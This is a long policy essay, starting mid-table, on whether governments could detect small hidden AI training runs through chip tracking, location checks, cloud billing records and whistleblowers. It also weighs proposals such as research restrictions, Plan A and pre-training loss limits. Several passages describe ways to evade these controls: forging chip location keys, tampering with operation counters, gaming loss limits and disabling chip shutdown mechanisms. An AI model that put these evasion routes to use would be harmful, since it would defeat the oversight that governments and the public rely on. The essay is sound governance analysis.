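| Assigned to a particular company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Assigned to China, but not to a company | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, including smaller companies and unknown buyers | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

They expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the middle two rows, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for about 12,500 clusters of 80 chips.

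Even the 15.7 million are less well traced than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates each company's holdings from financial disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports, without tracking individual chips by serial number. The estimates for the largest owners could easily be wrong by thousands of chips, so they can't show whether 80 have gone missing. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, so one newer chip can count as several. Its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips.

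Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to tell where it is or who uses it. For example, when OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch assigns them to Microsoft. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million of the chips, or 15%, although Epoch was looking only for large sites.

Concentrated ownership makes clusters easier to find. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Governments know where to find these companies, and all five keep detailed records of their equipment. Smaller buyers are harder to find. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, a purchase that analysts may well notice. A hundred cost about $3 million, an ordinary business equipment order.

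### Location checks on chips

A government could also use location checks to track a chip after its sale. In a check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart see protecting that key as the main security problem, because anyone who obtained it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

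The basic technique works on existing hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia has also developed monitoring software for data centres, announced in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. TechInformed reports that the software can estimate a chip's location from response times and that Nvidia planned to offer this first on its Blackwell chips.

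Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free to owners of its data-centre chips. But owners choose whether to install the software, and somebody running a secret cluster would not. The service can check cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, without this check.

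Congress may soon mandate some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. By November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026).

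On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach them to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The chip bills were not yet law in early December.

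The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

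The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the committee passed, which lists location checks as one of about four options. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed periodic audits, or a certificate from an American company that it still controlled all its chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be predictable, giving the owner time to prepare. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason.

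Congress wrote the act to stop smuggling, not to find training runs. In the text that Rehman quotes, the requirement doesn't cover chips that an American company sells to an American buyer and that never leave the country. A location check also gives only a rough position. It could show that 80 chips were in Ohio, as they should be, without detecting that they were training a dangerous model.

A government could learn what the chips were doing only if they counted their own operations and reported the total securely. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could tamper with them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counting, and that it would take another four years to become sufficiently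 widespread. If work started now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling threefold a year or faster, developers could match a 2026 run of 10^26 FLOP with 10^24 by early 2031.

### What cloud companies can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company already records for billing how many the developer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today. At 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, whether the customer rents 80 chips for a year or 1,000 for a month. A cloud company could therefore add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed, without looking at the customer's data or code.

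Monitoring by cloud companies is less hampered by small clusters than any other method of finding a training run after the chips have been bought. Small runs are still a problem, because a run of 10^22 FLOP takes only 7,000 chip-hours and would be hard to tell from thousands of other customers' projects. Each cloud company also sees only its own part of a customer's work, and none of them sees chips that a developer owns.

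The companies could learn more by classifying their customers' work. In one test Ansari reports, a program used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such programs on customers trying to avoid detection. At that accuracy, they would also produce many false alarms. If one customer in 1,000 were doing the training a government was looking for, and the program were right 95% of the time about guilty and innocent customers alike, it would flag about 50 innocent customers for every guilty one.

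American law currently does little to make companies report computing clusters or identify cloud customers. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, called for reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A one-month training run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth of that. The order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for doing so. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* describes those rules. The idea still has support in both parties, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed such checks.

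In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) found that Chinese companies could legally rent advanced American chips, even in data centres inside the United States. Cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what customers run, but generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy. One Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan considers this far too few to train a new frontier model. At 40% utilisation, though, they could do 10^24 FLOP in about five days, so a rental that looks harmless by 2026 standards would be more than enough for a brain-efficient run.

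The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict foreign customers' remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369–22 in January 2026, according to eeNews Europe, and it was still moving through Congress in July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, criticises the Senate version for covering customers who rent bare machines but not those who train on a managed service. Neither the House nor the Senate version targets American customers. Tan also suggests limiting licence reviews to clusters big enough for frontier training, which would make the law cheaper to enforce but would exempt the small clusters at issue here.

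### People who might report a run

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, because they have a strong record in other fields and can reveal almost any kind of violation. A witness can also explain what a cluster is for, which satellite images cannot show. Builders, electricians, suppliers and technicians all learn something about a site with 10,000 chips. A hundred chips in a container may need only a handful of people, and Koopmanschap and Barten also expect smaller sites to leave fewer such traces. But as sites shrink, the chance of a report need not fall as steeply as the cooling and power signals do, because one unhappy colleague is enough to expose a site.

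In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export control violations (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Informants could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The bill then went to the House. It could help expose smuggled clusters, but it would not reward an employee who reports a dangerous run on legally bought chips. Such a run might not be illegal now, so a worried employee may not know whom to tell. Proposals to monitor researchers directly would go much further.

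### Why consumer graphics cards fall outside

Most tracking schemes cover only chips designed for AI data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest following American export controls, which apply only to certain listed chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and leave open whether people could use them to break an agreement. Consumer graphics cards belong to gamers, designers and small businesses, who often own only one or two. General-purpose chips may also lack the built-in security that remote checks rely on. A register of every gaming PC would be far more intrusive than one of data-centre chips.

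The exclusion matters more for small training runs than for large ones. About 1,000 gaming cards like the RTX 4090 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A language-model run might well need more, because the cards have less memory than an H100 and slower links to one another. Even if no AI rule covered the purchase, buying 1,000 cards would leave sales records, and running them would use a lot of electricity. A run of 10^22 FLOP would need only about ten cards for a year, if the model fitted in their memory. Ten cards fit in an ordinary house and would not appear in the factory records of AI chips or the accounts of cloud companies.

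## Compute used before and after the training run

The lifetime estimate covers only one successful training run. Developers must first run experiments to find the learning method, and they need chips to run the finished model afterward. A project whose training run is too small to notice might still be detectable at either of these stages.

### What it took to find earlier methods

Peter Barnett measured the first stage for language models in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models that anyone can download. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of every model the original researchers trained for it. Where he could, he also recorded how fast their hardware was, because some innovations need many chips for only a short time. The last column below converts his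 hardware figures into H100s.

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 | less than a tenth of one |
| PTD-P, a way to split training across thousands of chips | 2021 | negligible | about 480 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute one step of a transformer | 2022 | 6×10^20 | about 3 |
| DeepMind's rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.05×10^23 | unknown |
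| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85×10^23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36 took negligible FLOP. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the result is unchanged. The one in the last row of the table used the most compute, which was less than half the lifetime estimate. The 36 together took about 1.5×10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in six weeks.

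The true total is higher because researchers publish the experiments that worked and usually leave out the failures, and other groups often use much more compute to check that a method still works in bigger models. Peter Barnett therefore treats his figures as a minimum for the compute researchers used. The discoveries could have been made with less, since researchers short of chips would have used compute more sparingly.

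The experiments are also growing. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, total compute rose about 2.5× a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rose about 1.3× a year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, as much compute as a whole brain-efficient run. But companies may be running bigger experiments mainly because they have more chips, so the trend doesn't show that discoveries are getting harder to make on small clusters.

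Peter Barnett found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100s. He concludes that such strict limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His count weights every innovation equally, though a few matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to the transformer and DeepMind's rule. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips from 2016, so they would easily have stayed within either limit. DeepMind's experiments would have far exceeded the FLOP limit. With only two such cases, it is hard to say whether the next important method will take little compute to develop.

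A strict limit might even make matters worse. Peter Barnett thinks it could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs. Those methods would bring a brain-efficient run closer.

### How much the leading laboratories spend on research

AI companies spend most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs for its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models they never released.

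These shares are estimates with wide margins of error. They also measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the difference in FLOP is probably smaller than the difference in dollars.

If the same shares applied to a brain-efficient run that cost $2.5 million, the whole project would spend $11 million to $26 million on compute, which a well-funded start-up could afford. That money would buy at most about 10^25 FLOP, spread over many runs, most of them much smaller than the final one. Nearly all of these runs would fall below a legal threshold for a single model's training compute.

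The leading laboratories work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly that year between research and inference. Half of that capacity, at 40% utilisation, could do 10^24 FLOP in about 50 minutes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, most of it on research and training.

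Nobody could hide organisations of this size. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers and gives a compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

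But outsiders could still miss a discovery made inside a company they know about. An experiment of 10^22 FLOP would occupy the research half of OpenAI's fleet for about 30 seconds, and no one outside could identify it from the company's power use or spending. Governments know which companies to question, but they would depend on those companies to tell them about a breakthrough.

### Who is likely to find the method first

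The leading laboratories have the best chance of finding the next improvement to language models, because they can try more ideas and test them at the scale at which they plan to use them. Peter Barnett's list of 36 innovations supports this. Companies produced 29 of them and academic groups only seven, although about half needed so little compute that a university could have developed them. Google developed the transformer, for example, which needed only eight chips. The list favours companies somewhat, because it covers methods that two companies chose to use, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues' work.

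Researchers are also starting to use AI for the research itself. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If AI systems come to do most of the work of finding new methods, a company with a million chips will be able to run far more AI researchers and bigger experiments than a university group.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes bases his case for a small group on how much tinkering people do on small clusters. He has in mind a new kind of method that gains ability much faster as compute increases, an effect that would already show up in small experiments. He also expects very little further work, perhaps 30 person-years at most, between the first version that does anything impressive and a superintelligence. A small group might therefore reach superintelligence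 before many people had heard of the method.

There is plenty of hardware for such groups to use. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

A large fleet is also less of an advantage if the method depends on understanding the brain. The half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet used for research would need about 90,000 years to run the 10^33 FLOP search that Cotra's genome anchor implies. So whoever finds the brain's algorithm will have to work out most of it through reasoning and small experiments, which don't require a million chips.

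Byrnes shows that a small group could find the method first, but he doesn't show that this is likely. The leading laboratories also run small experiments, and they can hire the people who have promising ideas. Peter Barnett's list of past improvements can't settle the question, because it covers only language models and Byrnes is talking about a method that doesn't exist yet.

### What changes once somebody has the method

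The second group to use a method doesn't need to repeat the experiments behind it. It can learn the method from a publication, a former employee or a theft, analyse the first group's model, or train on that model's output. Denain and Wu add that just knowing something is possible helps, because a follower can concentrate on the approach that worked. MiniMax spends an unusually large share of its research compute on final runs, and according to Anthropic it had also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. This fits the idea that followers can skip experiments. Z.ai doesn't fit it, because the share of research compute it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

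If followers can skip all the experiments, the cost of a project falls from between $11 million and $26 million to $2.5 million, the cost of the final run. The argument from the brain is strongest in this case. It requires only that the discovery gets out and that small groups can then afford to use it, even if a larger group made it.

Present experience suggests this would happen quickly. In October 2026, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, according to Epoch AI. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

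The lag could be longer for a new kind of AI. Every method on Peter Barnett's list is public, whereas the leading laboratories now keep many of theirs secret. Followers today also build on years of shared knowledge about transformers, and they would have much less of this for a new method. Byrnes's hardware estimate applies to three years after the method becomes widely known, by which time people will have made it more efficient. If a large laboratory develops the method first, governments may therefore have months or a few years before small projects can copy it, provided that the laboratory tells governments about the method and keeps it secure.

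### Raising an engineer and employing one

Once a training run is over, the owner can use the same chips to run the model. The amount of work the chips can do depends on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run the model.

For people the ratio is small. Byrnes estimates that raising an engineer takes 20 times as much compute as one year of the engineer's work. The brain runs at roughly the same rate throughout, so the ratio equals the number of years of upbringing. Counting up to age thirty, as the lifetime estimate does, makes it 30.

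A cluster that gives a model thirty years of experience in one year runs the model at thirty times human speed. After training, the same cluster can run thirty copies at human speed, or one copy thirty times faster. Calculating in FLOP gives about the same result. Doing 10^24 FLOP in a year takes an average of 3.2×10^16 FLOP/s, which is enough to run 32 copies if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Cluster | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Human-speed copies afterwards |
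|---|---|---|
| 80 H100s | 1 year | about 30 |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | about 400 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | about 4,000 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 24 minutes | about 690,000 |

The clusters easiest to hide can therefore run the fewest copies of an AI. If the brain needs only 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper bound, 80 H100s could run about 300 copies, while OpenAI's fleet could run nearly seven million. A different estimate would change both numbers but not their ratio.

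Thirty copies don't sleep or take weekends, so they work about as many hours as 130 people with 40-hour weeks. If they all have von Neumann's ability, Byrnes thinks fewer than thirty would be enough to create a deadly pandemic. Thirty copies are much less threatening if the danger is that AI systems take over an economy or win a war.

### Why the ratio for language models is so much larger

Karnofsky estimated that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much compute as running it for a year, whereas Byrnes puts the ratio at 20. At Karnofsky's ratio, a cluster that trained a model in a year could then run several hundred million copies of it. But that ratio fits a world in which training is extremely inefficient and only a few organisations can afford it, not one in which training is as efficient as the brain. A year of work at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 3×10^22 FLOP, so a ratio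 of 300 million implies a training run of about 10^31 FLOP. That is close to the lowest of the medians that Cotra got by extrapolating from the neural networks of 2020.

Actual language models fall in between. DeepSeek's V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and producing a token takes about a third of the compute of learning from one. Suppose that a model working at human speed gets through ten tokens a second, or about 315 million in a year without breaks. The ratio is then

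3 × 14.8 trillion ÷ 315 million ≈ 140,000

Ten tokens a second is a guess, but no reasonable alternative would bring the ratio down to 20. The high ratio is mostly another result of the poor sample efficiency of language models. A language model reads tens of thousands of times more text in training than it would process in a year of work, whereas a person has about as much experience in a year of childhood as in a year of employment.

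Shulman suggests another explanation, which is that a brain as large as ours would ideally learn for millions of years. The ratio for a fully trained brain would then also be in the millions, and the human ratio would be low only because our lives are short. Byrnes doubts this, partly because he doesn't think the brain has enough memory to make so much learning worthwhile. He also doesn't expect scaling laws for transformers to apply to the cortex.

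The difference matters for hidden clusters, because developers might reach the lifetime estimate by steadily improving language models. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek's reached human level with 10^24 FLOP of training. Chips do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. Denain and Wu assume that chips work at 5% to 20% of their peak rate during reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model. At those rates, 80 H100s could run roughly 5,000 to 20,000 copies at ten tokens a second. Each copy also needs working memory, which would reduce the number, but the workforce would still be much larger than thirty. The claim that a small cluster means a small workforce holds only for AI that needs as much compute to run as a brain.

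Developers can also make up for less training by using more compute when they run a model. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and pick the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training but might take only 10^24 with enough extra compute when the model runs. This makes a small training run more dangerous, but it also reduces how much work the copies can do. If each answer takes 100 attempts, the 5,000 to 20,000 copies can do only as much work as 50 to 200 copies making one attempt per answer.

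### Moving the model to other chips

A model's owner can run it on rented chips instead of the cluster that trained it. Under the assumptions used earlier for a $2.5 million run, an H100 rents for roughly $3.60 an hour. One copy at 10^15 FLOP/s needs two and a half H100s, so it costs about $9 an hour. Byrnes made a similar calculation in 2023, when eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips rented for less than $10 an hour, and argued that unlimited von Neumanns at that price would transform the world. An owner who could sell each copy's work for more than $9 an hour could use the profit to rent more chips, and the workforce would grow as long as there were chips to rent and customers for the work.

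Renting on that scale would be easier to notice than the training run. The owner would need accounts with cloud companies and a way to get paid, and the copies would have to deal with the outside world for months or years. But their work would look much like any other AI service. Ansari found that none of the compute thresholds he reviewed places any duty on inference, so a company could run 100,000 copies of a small model without having to tell anyone. A group that only wanted to design a weapon could keep its thirty copies on the original 80 chips, where they would use no more power than the training run.

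How easily a model spreads depends on its size, so the disagreement about the brain's memory matters here too. If Byrnes is right that a human-level model fits into 100 gigabytes, it could be sent over a one-gigabit internet connection in under 15 minutes. If a model needs a byte for every synapse, as Cannell believes, sending it over the same connection would take nine days, and few recipients would have enough chips to hold it.

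Byrnes doubts that the ratio of training compute to running compute matters much for governing AI. Even if the ratio is several hundred million, so that only a few closely watched organisations can train a dangerous model, he expects the weights to end up on the dark web sooner or later. People could then run the model without training anything, or fine-tune it for their own purposes with very little compute, which he thinks is about as risky as training a new one.

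Plenty of chips would be available to run copies of the AI. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million AI chips to stay unaccounted for, which could run about 400,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each. According to figures Byrnes cites, people had also bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming PCs. If his upper bound on the brain's compute is right, each could run roughly one copy at close to human speed.

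Byrnes is right that a leak would undo most of the benefit of controlling training, but it still matters when the leak happens. When training takes a giant cluster, a government can insist on good security before the run starts, and if the weights stay secret for two years, it has two years to prepare. If the run is hidden, the government gets no warning, and the owner can copy the model on the day it is finished.

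## Policies proposed in response

If learning methods keep improving, a dangerous training run may eventually be too small for governments to find. Governments could try to stop the methods from improving, use the time before runs become that small, regulate what models can do, or prepare society for many people having dangerous AI. Matthew Barnett argues that governments should not attempt a pause with no end date.

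### Restricting research as well as compute

Training requirements fall because people find better methods, so the most direct response is to restrict research into such methods. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would do this as well as limit training runs. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as work on better ways to spread one training run over many scattered clusters. Developers approved for a mid-sized run would have to use algorithms from a list of permitted ones that predate the treaty. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

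A limit on compute alone would lose nearly all its value over several years. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, then in five years a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what takes 2.4×10^26 FLOP today. Peter Barnett expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would require at least some restrictions on research.

He also argues for acting early. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, including the political influence of AI companies. He calls five almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

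Both ratings seem right. A government can seize chips, but it can't make people forget a method they have read about. A trained model is also hard to undo, because the weights of the best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

Since nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to act, Peter Barnett recommends starting with steps that cost little now. Governments would track chips, encourage small buyers to rent from cloud companies instead of owning hardware, pay for research into monitoring, and require developers to report their models' abilities. These steps would make a later restriction possible, but they would not slow algorithmic progress, so the compute needed to train dangerous AI would keep falling until governments imposed that restriction.

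Research is much harder to inspect than hardware. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. Peter Barnett describes several ways these methods could fail. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments that keep foreign inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. Even a country with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were looking for missiles, while an important AI project may need only a few people and eight chips, as the transformer did.

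Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. This helps less if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, because the person who works out the brain's algorithm may be a neuroscientist whom inspectors didn't think to interview. The small number of researchers would also stop helping once AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would then have to check how people were using existing models, which can run on a few chips.

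Officials would also have to define the research they were restricting. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of work that makes AI more capable, so that laws or voluntary commitments can limit how much compute companies use for it. The definition is deliberately broad, including some harmless work to avoid missing work that matters, but activities that use very little compute count as negligible. This is reasonable for slowing down companies whose progress depends on big experiments, but the experiments behind the transformer would have been negligible by this standard, as would at least nine of the 36 innovations that Peter Barnett studied.

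The treaty also needs nearly every country to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Using the time that compute control buys

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also called Plan A, treats control over chips as temporary. It describes what its authors think governments should do, not what they expect to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A blog post about the plan, Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls it an arms control deal, under which each country can take the time it needs to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

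*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) proposes that the two governments track 98.5% of AI chips and keep them at sites that auditors could inspect. They would need a year or two to develop the technology for checking on each other. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, and development would then pause in the middle of the decade at models as able as human geniuses. During the pause, researchers would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Millions of these models would then be put to work. The plan assumes that untrackable computing will not be feasible for about ten years.

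Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithmic advances. According to backslashN, the reasoning is that publication is safe as long as every cluster big enough to use the advances is monitored. But publication gives anyone running a hidden cluster the best methods known, so the safety work has to be finished before small clusters are enough to train dangerous AI.

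If the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as it has recently, it will fall about 60,000-fold in ten years, and a run that now takes 10^26 FLOP will take less than 2×10^21. Progress may well slow before then, because there is little evidence from the brain that methods can become that efficient. Even Byrnes's preferred inputs give 10^22 FLOP for a lifetime. However, the compute needed would fall to 10^24 FLOP in only about four years, before Plan A's pause begins. If auditors monitored 98.5% of today's 20 million chips, the other 300,000 would be enough for more than 3,700 clusters of 80.

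McCandlish's disclosure about Claude's training compute made the problem look more urgent. On 5 December 2026, backslashN asked whether unmonitored clusters would soon be dangerous or already were. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, since matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Another reader concluded that secret projects are easier than Plan A had modelled, so the pause could not last as long. Both may be right, because doing 10^26 FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100s, which few groups could get and hide today, but Plan A would still have to work in 2035.

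Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, about the large data centres that everyone knows of. A country could break the agreement, use its own data centres to improve AI very fast, and gain a decisive lead within days. Its rival would have to destroy the data centres before then, but the defector might have troops ready to defend them, or might have secretly disabled any shutdown mechanism on the chips. Forethought suggests that each country could put its data centres where its own forces are not allowed, and adds that this gets harder once more than two countries could defect this way.

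The United States could start slowing AI research without waiting for China. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, describes two options. The first would make leading companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. The second would let companies use AI in their research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Either rule would slow the companies that produce most new methods and leave foreign rivals less to copy. The rules would not restrict small groups outside those companies, although these groups would have fewer new methods to borrow.

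### Limits on what models can do

Governments would not have to keep lowering a limit on a model's abilities as training became more efficient, as they would a limit on compute. Compute has also become a less reliable guide to those abilities. Pre-training once made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, and current rules often leave out some of that compute.

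McCandlish wants rules to consider models' actual abilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. According to 凤凰网, he thinks that using the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had already left unregulated an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He supports Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers, though he thinks it may affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

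OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on pre-training loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that several of Pachocki's colleagues soon said this was not yet a specific proposal.

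GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. At the pace since early 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Anyone who chose a loss limit would therefore be guessing, as MIRI was when it chose one for compute.

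A loss limit would cover some runs that a compute threshold misses, because it applies regardless of how much compute the developer used. If better methods allowed a run of 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss as one of 10^26, the limit would treat both the same. The limit might not apply to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which may not learn by predicting text.

Companies can't currently compare their loss figures because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic also divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This lowers Anthropic's loss per token and makes its models look closer to any limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

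Cheating is a bigger concern, because a developer could deliberately raise a capable model's loss. Loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the text that comes next. A model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, even if it were extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki and described the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so a limit on pre-training alone would encourage companies to get more of their gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

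Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could break the limit and improve very quickly. This gap is serious if the worry is about small projects, because those methods may be what makes a run of 10^24 FLOP enough to produce dangerous AI. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit because any delay gives people more time, but they would prefer to combine it with limits on pre-training research. Governments would then have the same difficulty verifying those limits as they would under MIRI's treaty.

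Somebody has to check the companies' measurements, but the Rupture Brief found no provision for outside checks in Pachocki's essay or in a later one by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists some of what these evaluators would monitor, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute.

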